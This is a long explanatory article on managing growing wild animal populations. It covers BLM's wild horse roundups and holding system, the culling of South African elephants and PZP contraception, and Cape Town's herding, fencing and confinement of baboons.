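Horses that nobody adopts or buys stay with BLM. They go first to corrals, where staff feed them hay and prepare the more promising ones for adoption. Older horses and others unlikely to find a home usually move to large pastures, where they remain until they die.

Callie Scritchfield, a county commissioner and former rancher near the Colorado roundup, thinks keeping the horses in holding facilities is kinder than leaving them on the range. "You never see a skinny one in there," she told Sieg. She had seen wild horses starving, and once found one stuck in a mudhole where it had gone for the last of the water. Some advocates, however, compare the facilities to prisons.

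Both descriptions are partly right. A pasture provides grass, water and some room to move, and it protects a horse from drought. But BLM castrates the stallions it keeps, so a male on pasture will never lead a band or sire foals. He has also lost his companions and the land he knew.

Holding has its own dangers, especially in crowded corrals. In spring 2022 an outbreak of equine influenza killed more than 140 horses at BLM's corrals in Cañon City, Colorado. Burros do worse than horses after capture, and Wild Horse Education reports death rates as high as 24%. BLM's main programme tables list removals, adoptions and sales but not deaths in holding, so they don't show whether horses live longer there than on the range.

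Holding animals cost the Bureau of Land Management (BLM) $101 million in fiscal 2024, or 66% of the programme's spending, according to the agency's *Program Data*. The Congressional Research Service's *Wild Horse and Burro Management* (2025) puts the average cost of keeping one animal for life at about $27,500. Corrals account for 70% of the holding bill, although they house well under half the animals. BLM could save money by moving horses to pasture sooner, but it would then have fewer ready to show to adopters.

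### Why the herds keep growing

BLM estimates that a herd can double in about four years, because wild horses have almost no natural predators. If growth is steady, that is about 19% a year (1.19⁴ ≈ 2). At that rate, 85,466 animals would increase by about 16,000 in the next year.

In fiscal 2025 BLM removed 7,853 animals, about half the yearly gain. It also gave 921 fertility treatments, which would have reduced that gain by only about 6% even if each had prevented a birth. *BLM wild horse and burro population estimate climbs; 14,378 to be captured*, from Return to Freedom, another advocacy group, reports that BLM plans 14,378 removals and 1,064 treatments for 2026. That would hold the population roughly steady at more than three times the maximum.

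Getting down to the maximum would take much more. Jim Sedinger, a retired wildlife professor and council member of the Wildlife Society, a professional body, told Streater in March 2025 that BLM would have to remove more than 20,000 animals a year for perhaps five years. If the population started at that month's estimate of 73,130 and grew 19% a year, removing 20,000 a year would leave about 28,000 animals after five years, close to the target. Starting from the 2026 estimate, the same removals would leave about 58,000. When a herd grows this fast, a year's delay or an error in the count makes a big difference.

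The counts are uncertain. The estimate for burros rose 64% in two years, from about 14,600 in March 2024 to 23,943 in March 2026. Even a population that doubled every four years would have grown by only 41%, and BLM was removing burros throughout. BLM attributed the first year's jump to more extensive surveys. Some estimates also rest on old data. BLM last surveyed California's Waucoba-Hunter Mountain area in April 2011. Growth rates vary by place, from 7% to 24% a year, according to the National Academy of Sciences review that Wild Horse Education cites. The figure of 16,000 is therefore only a rough guide to what happens on the range.

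Removals can also make the remaining herd grow faster, since the horses left behind have more food and may raise more foals. BLM removed more than 63,000 animals from the range in five years, but Return to Freedom points out that the agency's latest population estimate is only 723 lower than the one from five years ago.

Advocates want BLM to use birth control instead. Catching a mare, giving her the most common contraceptive vaccine and releasing her costs about $2,500, and the cost of keeping one horse for life would pay for 11 such treatments. That vaccine generally works for only a year, but a newer one can last four years or more with a booster. Staff can dart mares in a few herds that tolerate people, but most herds avoid humans and range too widely, so BLM has to catch the mares first. Birth control also leaves the existing animals on the land for the rest of their lives, so Sedinger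 would reduce the herds first and then use contraception to keep them small.

The other obstacle is money. BLM spends two-thirds of its budget on animals already in captivity, which leaves little for keeping more from ending up there. In September 2026 it announced $30 million from the Department of Agriculture for fertility control. At $2,500 per treatment, the full amount would pay for about 12,000 treatments, 13 times as many as in fiscal 2025. Some of the money will go to training and staff, but this is the most promising recent change in the programme. BLM will also continue its roundups in fiscal 2027.

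### Thirst, hunger and cattle

The Bureau of Land Management (BLM) justifies the roundups by arguing that horses suffer when there are too many of them. *BLM Seeks Initial Input on Analysis of Wild Horse and Burro Management* (2026) describes the agency's work as "non-lethal action" that protects the land and makes animals less likely to starve or run out of water.

Removing wild horses from the range is sometimes plainly right. *BLM launches emergency rescue for wild horses facing food shortages in Oregon* (Deffenbaugh, 2026) reports on a herd at Riddle Mountain that had lost two-thirds of its forage to a wildfire. Many of those horses could have starved if they had been left there.

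The argument is weaker when used to justify every roundup. BLM staff in Colorado scored the captured horses' condition on a scale from 1 (emaciated) to 9 (very fat). Most scores were between 3 and 4, which means thin to moderately thin, and BLM repeatedly described the horses as in good condition. There were several times the permitted number of horses, and the summer was hot and dry, but they weren't starving. A thin horse in August may still die in a hard winter, so BLM could reasonably act before things get worse, though it could also have acted earlier by using birth control.

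Advocates reply that BLM blames horses for damage that cattle do as well. Troy Osborn, a range expert who used to work for the Forest Service, told Sieg that horses and cattle had both stripped some of the land near Meeker bare. Millions of cattle graze in the West. Ranchers answer that they can control where and when their cattle graze, while wild horses graze wherever they like all year. Because of this difference, cutting cattle numbers wouldn't by itself protect the land from a herd that doubles every four years, but it would let the land support more horses for longer. How much of the range horses should have is a political decision, and the horses' interests are only one part of it.

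The roundups also face political resistance. In September 2026, the Office of Rep. Neguse (2026) published a letter to the Interior Department with a request for an immediate freeze on further roundups after the one near Meeker.

### A protection that lasts one year at a time

When there are too many wild horses, the 1971 Act directs the government to destroy the old, sick and lame ones first, then capture healthy ones for adoption, according to the Congressional Research Service. The government is then to destroy any healthy horses that nobody wants to adopt, "in the most humane and cost efficient manner possible."

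BLM and the Forest Service have not used their power to destroy healthy animals since 1982. For most of the past few decades, Congress has also added a clause to the Interior Department's annual funding law that forbids BLM to spend the money on killing healthy horses or on sales that lead to slaughter. The clause restricts only that year's spending, so the instruction to kill remains in the Act. If Congress left the clause out once, BLM could legally start killing unwanted horses, although it would not have to act at once and a public outcry might stop it.

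Officials in several administrations have considered lethal options, and those under President Donald Trump have repeatedly asked for them. The Intercept (2018) reported that the first Trump administration wanted to drop the clause, and that the Forest Service was considering selling horses from Devil's Garden in California "without limitations." In its fiscal 2020 budget request, BLM again asked Congress to lift the restrictions. Congress kept them, and since that year it has usually applied a similar clause to the Forest Service.

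The same thing happened in the latest budget. Trump's request for fiscal 2026 omitted the ban on killing healthy animals and proposed cutting the horse programme to $106 million. Congress restored the ban in *Public Law 119–74* (23 January 2026). E&E News' *Congress preserves BLM renewable energy, conservation lands funding* reports that lawmakers settled on $144 million for the programme.

Trump's request for fiscal 2027, which began in October 2026, again leaves out the ban. Amundson and Block (2026), who campaign for animal protection, warned that this would allow tens of thousands of animals to be killed or sold for slaughter. According to Return to Freedom's *House takes step toward protecting wild horses, burros*, the request would also cut the programme's budget by a third, but the House subcommittee's bill keeps the funding and the bans on killing and slaughter sales. The House Appropriations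 Committee had approved its version by June. In early September, Roll Call expected Congress to keep the protection again, but there was no final law for the year yet.

Some wildlife professionals think Congress should drop the clause. Sedinger argues that BLM cannot control the herds while it has to keep every unwanted horse for life, and that it should be free to put them down or sell them for slaughter. Dean Bolstad, who used to run the horse programme, does not support killing the horses. He told Streater that the current system was unsustainable, but that horse advocates had enough influence to prevent any lethal alternative.

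The horses therefore depend on people who like them winning the same argument every year, while the cost of keeping them strengthens the other side's case. Representative Vern Buchanan has proposed a permanent ban on slaughtering horses for human consumption and on selling or exporting them for that purpose, and a House committee added a version of it to a transport bill in May 2026. The ban would end most of the slaughter trade, but BLM would still have the authority to destroy healthy horses that nobody adopts, so those in holding would still need the yearly clause.

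## South Africa's fenced elephants: birth control in place of culling

Vets in South Africa have given wild elephants birth control since 1996, and on some reserves they have kept nearly every adult female on it for years. Birth control plays only a small part in the management of America's wild horses, so these elephants are a better guide to how it affects animals that live in families. South Africa also has a long record of culling, the alternative to birth control. Kruger National Park used to cull its elephants and send some of the orphans to other parks.

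South Africa had about 44,000 elephants at the end of 2024, according to the Department of Forestry, Fisheries and the Environment's *National Elephant Heritage Strategy* (2026), and the number is rising. Most live in state parks such as Kruger, but 89 smaller fenced reserves also have elephants. Poachers kill fewer than one elephant in 10,000 a year. Unlike some other African countries, which are losing their elephants, South Africa is running out of places to put them.

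### Why fenced reserves fill up

In open country, droughts, fires and predators kill many young elephants, and cows short of food calve less often. *How Immunocontraception Can Contribute to Elephant Management in Small, Enclosed Reserves* (Druce, Mackey and Slotow, 2011) explains how a small reserve removes these checks. Managers supply water all year, control fires and keep lion groups too small to hunt elephants, and the fence stops the elephants from leaving.

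One example is the Munyawana Conservancy, a reserve of about 200 square kilometres in KwaZulu-Natal. Females there were ready to breed at nine, while elsewhere it can take until 17. Munyawana's females then had a calf about every three years instead of every four or five, and very few elephants were old enough to die of old age. The main herd grew by 9.4% a year. In July 2003 managers moved four families to other reserves, which cut the population from about 107 to 66, but three years later it had risen to 88.

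Moving families also requires somewhere to send them, and South Africa lacks new areas suitable for elephants, according to *Porcine zona pellucida vaccine immunocontraception of African elephant (Loxodonta africana) cows* (Bertschinger, Delsink and colleagues, 2018). If a reserve does nothing, its elephants may strip the vegetation that other species need and eventually go hungry themselves, as the herds fenced into Sri Lanka's parks did.

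### Kruger's culls and the orphans

From the late 1960s until the mid-1990s, Kruger's managers killed elephants to keep the population down. They shot the adults and older juveniles of a family and caught some of the youngest to stock new reserves. The park stopped after public opposition grew. Bertschinger and colleagues cite the public's dislike of culling as one reason for developing a contraceptive. Kruger later removed fences on its border with Mozambique and closed some artificial waterholes. According to Live Science's *Elephant Contraception?*, elephants then have to walk farther to eat and drink, so more calves die, especially in droughts. Small reserves surrounded by farms, however, cannot remove their fences.

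Pilanesberg National Park, which covers 500 square kilometres in the northwest of the country, received 78 of Kruger's orphans in 1981, 1983 and 1993. None was older than about ten, because trucks then could not carry a bigger elephant. The park had no adult bulls. Its only adult females were two tame 19-year-olds who had been brought back from the United States in 1982 and became the matriarchs of the herds.

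As the orphaned males grew up, they began to kill rhinos. Adult male elephants go through periods of *musth*, a state of high testosterone and aggression, normally starting at about age 28. Slotow and van Dyk (2001), in *Role of delinquent young "orphan" male elephants in high mortality*, found that Pilanesberg's young males were entering musth about ten years early. They estimated from park records that elephants had killed up to 49 white rhinos, including confirmed deaths in 1994 and 1996 and a probable earlier wave in 1992.

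Early in 1998 the park brought in six bulls from Kruger, aged between 25 and 35. *Ranging of older male elephants introduced to an existing small population* (Slotow and van Dyk, 2004) reports that the radio-collared bulls explored the park and then settled. None headed for Kruger, whereas many of the males moved in Sri Lanka had set off for home. The young males' periods of musth became shorter. Science News' *Really big guys restrain youth violence*, which covers a 2000 *Nature* study by Slotow and colleagues, reports that the killing died down.

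The same remedy seems to have worked in Hluhluwe-Umfolozi Park, which makes it less likely that the first park improved by chance, even though rhino deaths there had come in waves. In Hluhluwe-Umfolozi, young males from Kruger's culls killed 58 white and five black rhinos between 1991 and 2001, or about six a year. The park brought in ten older bulls in May 2000. According to *Killing of black and white rhinoceroses by African elephants in Hluhluwe-Umfolozi Park*, elephants killed only two rhinos between September 2000 and October 2001. The change in musth also explains how older bulls could have had this effect, so it is fairly safe to conclude that the young males had needed them around.

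Sparing these calves was surely better for them than shooting them, but Kruger's managers treated each one as a separate animal to save. Their plan made no provision for the calves growing up without older elephants. The damage took more than a decade to become visible.

### Testing the orphans' social knowledge

The females and their families seemed to cope better, since they formed stable groups and bred. In *Effects of social disruption in elephants persist decades after culling*, Shannon, Slotow and colleagues (2013) tested whether these elephants had still missed out on something by comparing Pilanesberg's elephants with those of Amboseli, a park in Kenya where elephant families have lived with relatively little disturbance.

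The researchers parked a vehicle 100 metres from an elephant family and played the call of an adult female through a loudspeaker. A family that feels threatened bunches together around its young. A well-informed matriarch should save this response for callers who might be dangerous, such as strangers and older females, since older females tend to dominate younger ones.

In one experiment, elephant families heard recorded calls from a familiar female, a less familiar female from their own park, and a stranger from the other park. Amboseli's elephants bunched together more often for the stranger than for the familiar female, while Pilanesberg's showed no clear difference. This is weak evidence that the parks differ, because the Pilanesberg estimate comes from only 57 playbacks to 14 families and is so imprecise that the true response there could be as strong as in Amboseli.

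The other experiment is more convincing. The researchers altered recorded calls so that the same stranger sounded 15, 25, 35, 45 or 55 years old, then played them 81 times to 32 families in Amboseli and 52 times to 13 families in Pilanesberg. In Amboseli, families were more likely to bunch the older the caller sounded. By the study's estimate, the odds of bunching were about 14 times higher for a caller that sounded 55 than for one that sounded 15 (e^(0.066 × 40) ≈ 14). Pilanesberg's families bunched about as readily overall, but were no more likely to do so for older callers, which posed the greater threat. The difference between the parks in the effect of age was statistically significant (P = 0.02).

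Pilanesberg's matriarchs were younger, with none over 47, but the Amboseli result held when the researchers left out the oldest ones there. The comparison of only two populations is a harder problem. Pilanesberg had about 200 elephants behind a fence and Amboseli about 1,500, so Pilanesberg's elephants may simply have had less practice with strangers. The study also cannot separate the effects of the shock of the cull from those of the move or the years without elders. Still, culling probably did lasting harm. A 2025 review, *Knowledge transmission, culture and the consequences of social disruption in wild elephants*, found that the most profound social changes followed poaching, culling and severe drought, which can all remove a large part of a population at once.

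### How the vaccine works

South African reserves use a contraceptive called PZP, short for porcine zona pellucida. The *zona pellucida* is the protein coat around a mammal's egg, and a sperm has to attach to this coat to fertilise the egg.

Technicians extract these proteins from the ovaries of slaughtered pigs and mix them with an *adjuvant*, a substance that strengthens the immune response. A vet shoots an elephant cow in the rump with a dart that injects the mixture and drops out. Her immune system treats the pig proteins as foreign and makes antibodies against them. Her own eggs are coated in similar proteins, so the antibodies stick to the eggs too and cover the places where sperm would attach. She still ovulates and mates but doesn't conceive. The antibodies fade, so she needs one or two boosters within weeks of the first dose and another every year.

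The vaccine doesn't end existing pregnancies. Elephants carry their calves for 22 months, so births continue for almost two years after treatment starts.

*Non-lethal elephant population control methods* (Garaï, Bates and colleagues, 2018) compares PZP with two other methods, vasectomy and a vaccine against GnRH, the hormone that triggers the production of sex hormones. In males, the vaccine lowers testosterone and shrinks the testicles, and it feminised those that vets treated before puberty. Because it can suppress musth, it might also upset the ranking among bulls. Vasectomy doesn't change a bull's hormones, but it requires a general anaesthetic and a specialist surgical team, and is in practice permanent. Garaï and colleagues recommended PZP for free-ranging herds, vasectomy only after careful thought, and the GnRH vaccine only for captive elephants.

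### Makalali and the reserves that followed

In the first trials, in Kruger in 1996, vets vaccinated 21 cows and gave 18 others a placebo. A year later, 44% of the vaccinated cows were pregnant, against 89% of the placebo group, so the vaccine had prevented only about half the pregnancies. When the vets gave another ten cows their boosters closer together, only two became pregnant.

The vaccine worked much better at Greater Makalali, a private reserve. In 2000 vets treated all 18 cows of breeding age there, and from the third year the cows had no calves until managers stopped giving some of them boosters. The herd's growth fell from 8.9% a year to between 1% and 3% by 2016. The herd kept growing because the managers wanted some births and let each young cow have her first calf before treating her.

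By 2005 six more reserves had joined. Across all seven, vets treated 108 cows, which had 35 calves in the first year, 22 in the second and none in the next four. Larger herds are harder to treat because vets can't recognise every cow and miss some. At Tembe Elephant Park, which had about 200 elephants, births fell from 10–14 a year to 3–5. By 2018 more than 800 cows on 26 reserves were receiving the vaccine.

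The treatment can frighten the elephants. At Makalali, vets at first darted the cows from a vehicle, but the cows learned to recognise its sound and keep away. The team could then treat only 1.5 cows a day, down from six. From 2005 the vets worked only from a helicopter, which let them dart 23 cows in under an hour. *Implementing immunocontraception in free-ranging African elephants at Makalali conservancy* reports that people could approach the herds again within a day. It puts the cost in 2005 at 880 to 1,000 rand per elephant per year.

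In *Lack of Spatial and Behavioral Responses to Immunocontraception Application in African Elephants*, Delsink, Kirkpatrick and colleagues (2013) looked at where Makalali's herds ranged, how families split and rejoined, and how the elephants courted and mated. Over 11 years, the researchers found that contraception had no detectable effect on behaviour or social life beyond minor disturbance on the mornings when the helicopter came. But some cows were still calving, so the study cannot show what would happen to a family with no calves.

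Much of this evidence comes from people with a stake in the vaccine. Bertschinger's university produces it, and Delsink works for Humane Society International, an animal protection group. This matters little for the birth figures, because newborn elephants are easy to spot, but other researchers should check the finding that the herds' behaviour did not change.

The vaccine's effect may be less likely to wear off after longer treatment. At Makalali, four of five younger cows treated for four to six years conceived again, between 18 months and eight years after their last dose. Three cows treated for 12 or 13 years had still not conceived three to four years after their last dose. They may only need more time, but a manager who keeps a cow on PZP for a decade should assume that she may never calve again.

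### Longer lives and fewer calves

The evidence that treated animals live longer comes from horses. On Assateague Island, off the coast of Maryland and Virginia, managers have used PZP on wild mares since the vaccine's early days. In *Immunocontraception and increased longevity in equids*, Kirkpatrick and Turner (2007) calculated the average age at death of 128 horses with known birth and death dates.

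| Horses | Number | Average age at death |
|---|---|---|
| Untreated mares | 42 | 6.4 years |
| Mares treated for 1–2 years | 11 | 10.2 years |
| Mares treated for 3 years or more | 19 | 19.9 years |
| Stallions | 56 | 10.3 years |

The comparison greatly exaggerates the effect. A mare had to live long enough to receive three years of treatment, so one that died at two could only be counted as untreated. But pregnancy and nursing are hard on a mare, and treated mares were in better condition, so part of the gain is probably real. Assateague's managers wanted to reduce the herd from 175 horses. They stopped its growth within two years, but the decline became apparent only after eight, partly because the treated mares lived so long.

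The vaccine may also have disrupted bands of horses on Shackleford Banks, an island in North Carolina. Researchers followed mares there through two breeding seasons and found that those on PZP changed bands more often than the others. A mare that keeps coming into heat without conceiving may have less reason to stay with one stallion. Elephant cows live with their female relatives rather than with a bull, so they may be less likely to leave their families.

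Cows on birth control come into heat more often than they otherwise would, since an untreated cow spends most of her adult life pregnant or nursing. *Non-invasive assessment of the reproductive cycle in free-ranging female African elephants* gives the cycle of captive elephants as 13 to 17 weeks, so a cow that never conceives could come into heat three or four times a year. Druce and colleagues mention a concern that repeated heats without a calf might make cows depressed. Another worry is that young females would miss *allomothering*, in which they help look after other cows' calves and learn how to be mothers. Nobody has shown that either happens, but few herds have gone without calves long enough for anyone to find out.

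Munyawana's managers tried to avoid the problem by rotating the treatment, so that each family would have a new calf at least every two or three years. Druce and colleagues modelled how the population would grow from about 100 elephants in 2006.

| Plan | Growth per year | Elephants in 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| No contraception | 7.6% | 469 |
| One calf per cow every 6 years | 5.1% | 259 |
| The reserve's actual plan | 4.2% | 230 |
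| One calf every 8 years, the first at age 19 | 3.2% | 178 |

Even the strictest of these plans lets the population grow by about 80% in 20 years. Stopping all births would eventually shrink it, but after 20 years the youngest elephant would be about 20, and a whole generation would have grown up with no younger elephants around. The more calves a reserve allows each family, the sooner it runs out of room.

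Contraception is still far better for elephants than culling. It leaves families intact and prevents births instead of killing or orphaning calves. It also compares well with the thirst and hunger that limit elephant numbers in open country by killing many calves. Druce and colleagues defend it partly as a way to imitate the effect of droughts and predators on the birth rate without the deaths.

Much of a herd's life revolves around its calves, and a treated cow and her family lose years of that because a manager has decided how many elephants the land should hold. The manager usually has a good reason, but people partly created the problem by building the fence and pumping the water. No one knows how much a cow minds, and the births, movements and associations that researchers have measured would not show it.

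### The culls proposed in 2026

Under South Africa's 2008 rules, which the government's new strategy still describes as current, managers must begin with nonlethal methods and cull elephants only when those are not feasible. The *National Norms and Standards for the Management of Elephants in South Africa* (2023), whose legal standing is unclear, allows culling only after managers have "considered, evaluated and rejected" every other option. It also forbids them to shoot a member of a social unit unless they shoot the whole unit. This makes sense after Pilanesberg, but it prevents traumatised orphans by having the young killed along with the adults.

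Under that wording, a manager has to consider contraception but need not have tried it. According to the same text, the vaccine cannot quickly reduce a population. Elephants can live for about 60 years, and if 1% of a herd of 1,000 died each year and none were born, about 900 would remain after a decade. Contraception therefore works best when started early. Managers who wait until a reserve has too many elephants can plausibly say that only killing or removing some will help.

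Several authorities now say that culling is necessary. Pinnock (2026), in *Ezemvelo seems set on a massive elephant cull in KZN*, reports that Ezemvelo, the wildlife agency of KwaZulu-Natal, told Parliament in June that culling 1,220 elephants was inevitable and that the province had approved it. Pinnock argues that the plan lacks a scientific basis. Klarmann (2026), in *Culling elephants is a last resort*, asks whether the culls planned there and in North West province are necessary or result from a failure to use nonlethal methods properly. Both could be true, since a reserve that neglected birth control for years would have more elephants than birth control could then manage.

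Scientists who want to keep culling as an option don't reject contraception. Jeanetta Selier helped write the 2018 recommendation in favour of PZP, and Sam Ferreira was among the researchers who found no harm to behaviour at Makalali. Selier and Ferreira (2026) argue in *When it comes to elephant management, one crucial question must be asked* that every tool carries risk and that each reserve needs clear objectives and evidence from its own land. Selane (2026) reports in *Scientists defend elephant culling and contraception plans amid MP pushback* that in August scientists defended plans for both methods before members of Parliament, who also objected to trophy hunting as a possible method.

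The hearings covered Pilanesberg and Madikwe, another fenced reserve in North West. allAfrica's *South Africa* (2026), an opinion piece by Adam Cruise, describes 34 scenarios that scientists had modelled for the two parks, with different mixtures of contraception, translocation and killing. Cruise objects that Ferreira spoke of economic opportunities from elephants selected for killing, although Ferreira had also said that managers should first establish what the ecology required. Pilanesberg's managers are considering whether to start shooting elephants. Some of the calves that Kruger's teams spared in 1981 may still be alive there, at around fifty years old.

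## Cape Town's baboons: driven out of the suburbs every day

About 70 rangers work from sunrise to sunset, every day of the year, to keep wild baboons out of Cape Town's suburbs. *On the Fence* (Walsh, O'Riain et al., 2023) describes how they herd the troops with shouts and whistles, and may fire paintballs only if the animals keep coming. This hazing needs people present, whereas a fence works unattended and a contraceptive dart lasts for months. The city has relied on rangers since 2001. In November 2026, the authorities gave up on hazing for one troop and put 44 baboons behind an electric fence for the rest of their lives.

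### Baboons and suburbs on the same low ground

The Cape Peninsula is a strip of mountains and coast running south from the city. *Survey of Infections Transmissible Between Baboons and Humans, Cape Town, South Africa* (Drewe, O’Riain and colleagues, 2012) puts the peninsula's population at about 470 chacma baboons in 16 troops. Farms and suburbs had cut these troops off from all other baboons. Mongabay (2025) reports 360 baboons in 2000 and more than 600 in 2024, or growth of about 2% a year.

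Baboons do best on low ground, which is also where people build. According to *Landscape requirements of a primate population in a human-dominated environment*, very little of the land that suits baboons is still undeveloped, and rangers usually have to push the troops uphill into poorer habitat.

The suburbs also have better food. Fehlmann, O'Riain and colleagues estimated in *Extreme behavioural shifts by baboons exploiting risky, resource-rich, human-modified environments* (2017) that most urban food gives a baboon about ten times as much energy per bite as wild food. Baboons can live entirely on natural vegetation, but they often prefer richer food, which they take from gardens, bins, houses, cars and people's hands. They may also exchange diseases with people. Drewe and colleagues tested 27 baboons and found that 56% had antibodies that reacted to human viruses, although the researchers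 thought the risk to either species was low.

People in Cape Town have long disagreed about whether to manage the baboons or the people. A city official told National Geographic (2016) that the programme existed to benefit residents and visitors. Trethowan, a critic, replied that nobody can manage baboons but that the city could manage people, for example by providing safe picnic areas and imposing heavy penalties for feeding the animals. She feared that the baboons would otherwise disappear. Instead, their numbers have grown, and by 2021 O'Riain, who directs a wildlife institute at the University of Cape Town, thought they needed contraceptives.

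### How well hazing works

Rangers can cut the time baboons spend in urban areas by up to 67%, according to research that Walsh and colleagues cite. In tests of other deterrents, reflective light prisms did not change where a troop went, but "bear bangers", small cartridges that go off loudly in the air, were very effective at keeping baboons out of a residential area.

In *Cape Town's baboon programme*, O'Riain (2021) wrote that the baboons were spending more time in natural habitat and that people were injuring and killing fewer of them. O'Riain also co-wrote the 2017 study, which reports that people cause dozens of baboon deaths each year. Both can be true, since deaths can fall a lot and still number in the dozens. In a population of about 500, two dozen deaths would be roughly one animal in 20. O'Riain has co-written much of the research on these baboons, so an independent count of deaths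 would be useful.

Fehlmann and colleagues studied how raiders get past the rangers by following a troop of about 60 baboons from April to July 2014. The troop had been raiding the edge of the suburbs for years. Two teams of five rangers took turns guarding it from about 7 a.m. to 5 p.m. The researchers put tracking collars on eight adult males, since males raid most often, and got data from six. The collars recorded each male's position every five minutes and his movements continuously.

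The males spent 1.8% of their time in urban areas. For most of the day they did little and stayed typically about 300 metres from the urban edge. Then they dashed in, took food and left, usually within about 11 minutes. They spent 9.5% of their time foraging, compared with between 20% and 59% for baboons studied elsewhere in Africa.

The time that baboons spend in town is a poor guide to how much trouble they cause there, so the 1.8% and 67% figures are both less impressive than they look. The collars ran for about 10.5 hours a day, and 1.8% of that is 11 minutes, the length of one raid. The collars recorded 49 raids in 60 days of tracking, or about four per male every five days. A male could therefore stay out of town for 98% of the day and still raid property on most days. However, these were frequent raiders from a single troop, and each wore a working collar for only about ten days, so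 most baboons probably raid much less.

### What a baboon can learn from a paintball

After the tracking ended, the researchers asked 11 rangers to each colour in a map of the area to show where the baboons could go at any time, where they could go for part of the day, and where rangers always chased them away. The rangers largely agreed about the built-up areas but agreed less about the land just outside them.

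University of Cape Town's *Canny raiding baboons find loophole in strategy to manage them* (2016) describes a related study of the same kind of herding. The troop avoided the urban area but favoured nearby land that had trees to escape into and where the rangers disagreed about what to do. From there the baboons made short raids on the nearest properties. They could have learned to do this just by noticing that people chased them less often in some places than in others, without understanding that the rangers disagreed.

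The boundary that the rangers enforce depends on who owns the land and what they use it for, and much of it has no mark on the ground that a baboon could recognise. The raiding males had learned a great deal from the rangers, but mostly about how rangers behave. A baboon can learn where people have chased it, which people to watch for, and roughly how long it can stay in a garden before somebody comes, but its experience could not teach it that the garden belongs to someone.

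Herding can also have unintended effects. *Postpartum cessation of urban space use by a female baboon* explains that rangers concentrate on adult males, which gives low-ranking females a chance to slip into town. A new mother who does this may put her infant at risk, because if rangers drive the troop's top male out of town, he can't protect it from another male who might kill it. The study follows one mother, who stopped going into town after she gave birth, possibly because she feared for her infant.

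Nunny's test is whether an animal can find enough food elsewhere. Keeping baboons out of kitchens is easy to defend by that test, but rangers also push them off good natural land near the houses because they need a buffer between the troop and the first garden, and that is harder to defend. The landscape study also found that people still injured baboons at very high rates in the troops that rangers followed. It attributed this to competition for low ground rather than to a few badly behaved animals, so a manager who removed the worst raiders could expect others to replace them.

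### A fence that a baboon can understand

An electric fence marks the boundary with a shock that comes at the same place every time, whoever is on duty. The fence at Zwaanswyk, a suburb of large plots with fruit trees and vegetable patches, runs for 2.3 kilometres along the border of Table Mountain National Park. It is 2.4 metres high and continues below ground to stop animals digging under it. It has 12 live wires on the outside of a mesh and an overhang at the top. Each pulse lasts three thousandths of a second and makes a baboon lose its grip, so it can't climb over.

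Researchers used a GPS collar to compare a troop's movements before and after the fence went up. Afterward, the area the troop used most no longer overlapped with the suburb. Because the fence needed no buffer, the baboons could also feed right up to the wires, which gave them back some of their land. One troop and one fence are not much evidence, but the result is far clearer than anything reported for rangers.

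Other suburbs with the same trouble have not built a fence as Zwaanswyk did. Late in 2020, Walsh and colleagues emailed a survey about a fence to 1,192 residents of Kommetjie, a coastal suburb of about 3,000 people next to a troop of 41 baboons. The survey included a short video about the benefits of a fence, which some people saw near the start and others near the end. Seeing the video first raised the probability of supporting a fence by about 15 percentage points. Among those who saw it late and then answered the question again, support rose from 36% to 50%.

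The random order makes it fairly certain that the video changed people's answers. It is less clear that the change would last, because people gave their second answer within minutes of watching a video that favoured fences. Even then, half of them did not support a fence, and their objections were not only about cost and concern for the baboons.

### Killing as part of the programme

The programme has always been mostly nonlethal, but managers have also killed baboons. Walsh and colleagues report that the methods used in Cape Town include killing habitual raiders that put people or other baboons at risk.

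The City of Cape Town, the provincial conservation agency CapeNature, and SANParks, which manages the national parks, now run the programme through a joint task team. In November 2025 they approved an action plan that calls for baboon-proof fences, with rangers to watch and maintain them. Mongabay reports that under the plan, managers will kill baboons that get through the northern fence.

*Human–Wildlife Coexistence in Urban Wildlife Management* looks at several plans from American cities that want to live with coyotes. These plans also keep killing as a last resort, but set different conditions for it. Denver allows it when an identifiable coyote has had "fairly serious aggressive interactions with humans", and rejects general culls because new coyotes would move into the empty territory. Davis, in California, won't pay for anyone to trap and kill coyotes unless there is a clear and immediate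 threat to public safety.

Cape Town's rule is easier to apply than Denver's, which leaves officials to argue about what counts as fairly serious aggression. It also has a practical rationale, since a baboon that has learned to get past a fence will probably do it again, and others may copy it. But a baboon could be killed under this rule for climbing after fruit, even if it never threatened anybody.

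The authorities also considered getting rid of whole troops. Daily Maverick's *Cape Peninsula baboons face uncertain future with culling, removal on the cards* (2025) reported in July that the task team wanted to remove five "splinter" troops, totaling more than 120 baboons, about a fifth of the population. The team was considering killing them, moving them elsewhere or confining them in a sanctuary. An independent panel reviewed the draft action plan, and the authorities released the panel's findings in August, according to SANParks' *Independent Experts’ Review Of Draft Action Plan For Baboon Management Now Available* (2025).

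At first the task team thought that killing the baboons would be kinder than keeping them captive for life. In allAfrica's *Baboons Are Safe for Now* (2026), Nicoli Nattrass, a researcher at the University of Cape Town, writes that the team changed its mind after long consultation with an advisory group of residents' associations, baboon advocates, academics and the SPCA, an animal welfare society. It then chose a sanctuary for two troops from Simon's Town, on the peninsula's eastern shore. The consultation may have turned up better evidence about life in a sanctuary. It may also have shown that the public would not accept the killing, a reason unrelated to the baboons' welfare.

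### The road to the enclosure

Two welfare groups, Baboon Matters and Beauty Without Cruelty, and two individuals had already sued the three authorities over the management of the baboons. They dropped the case in December 2024, according to CapeNature's *Withdrawal of Litigation welcomed by Cape Peninsula Baboon Management Joint Task Team* (2024). At that point the authorities were hiring rangers on short contracts while they arranged a longer-term partnership with the non-profit Shark Spotters.

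The final plan provided for R27 million of fencing and sanctuary buildings and set strict caps on the number of baboons, according to Daily Maverick. On 25 February 2026 the Western Cape High Court dismissed an attempt to stop the plan. CapeNature's *Final Action Plan for baboons includes a sanctuary, fencing, and more* (2026) reports that the court found the applicants had no standing and had abused the court's process. The court confirmed that the authorities had the power to carry out the plan, but that does not settle whether confining healthy baboons is right.

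In a later case, however, the same court issued an interim order in July restricting the tools that managers could use on baboons in Betty's Bay, a town outside the peninsula (Pinnock, 2026, *Court clips the wings of weapons-based baboon control*).

David Gaynor, a baboon researcher who co-wrote the Kommetjie survey, had proposed a fence for Simon's Town and found a funder. In *Baboon-proof logic*, Gaynor (2026) argued against removing the troops before anyone had tried the fence. The task team rejected the fence, and builders started on the sanctuary.

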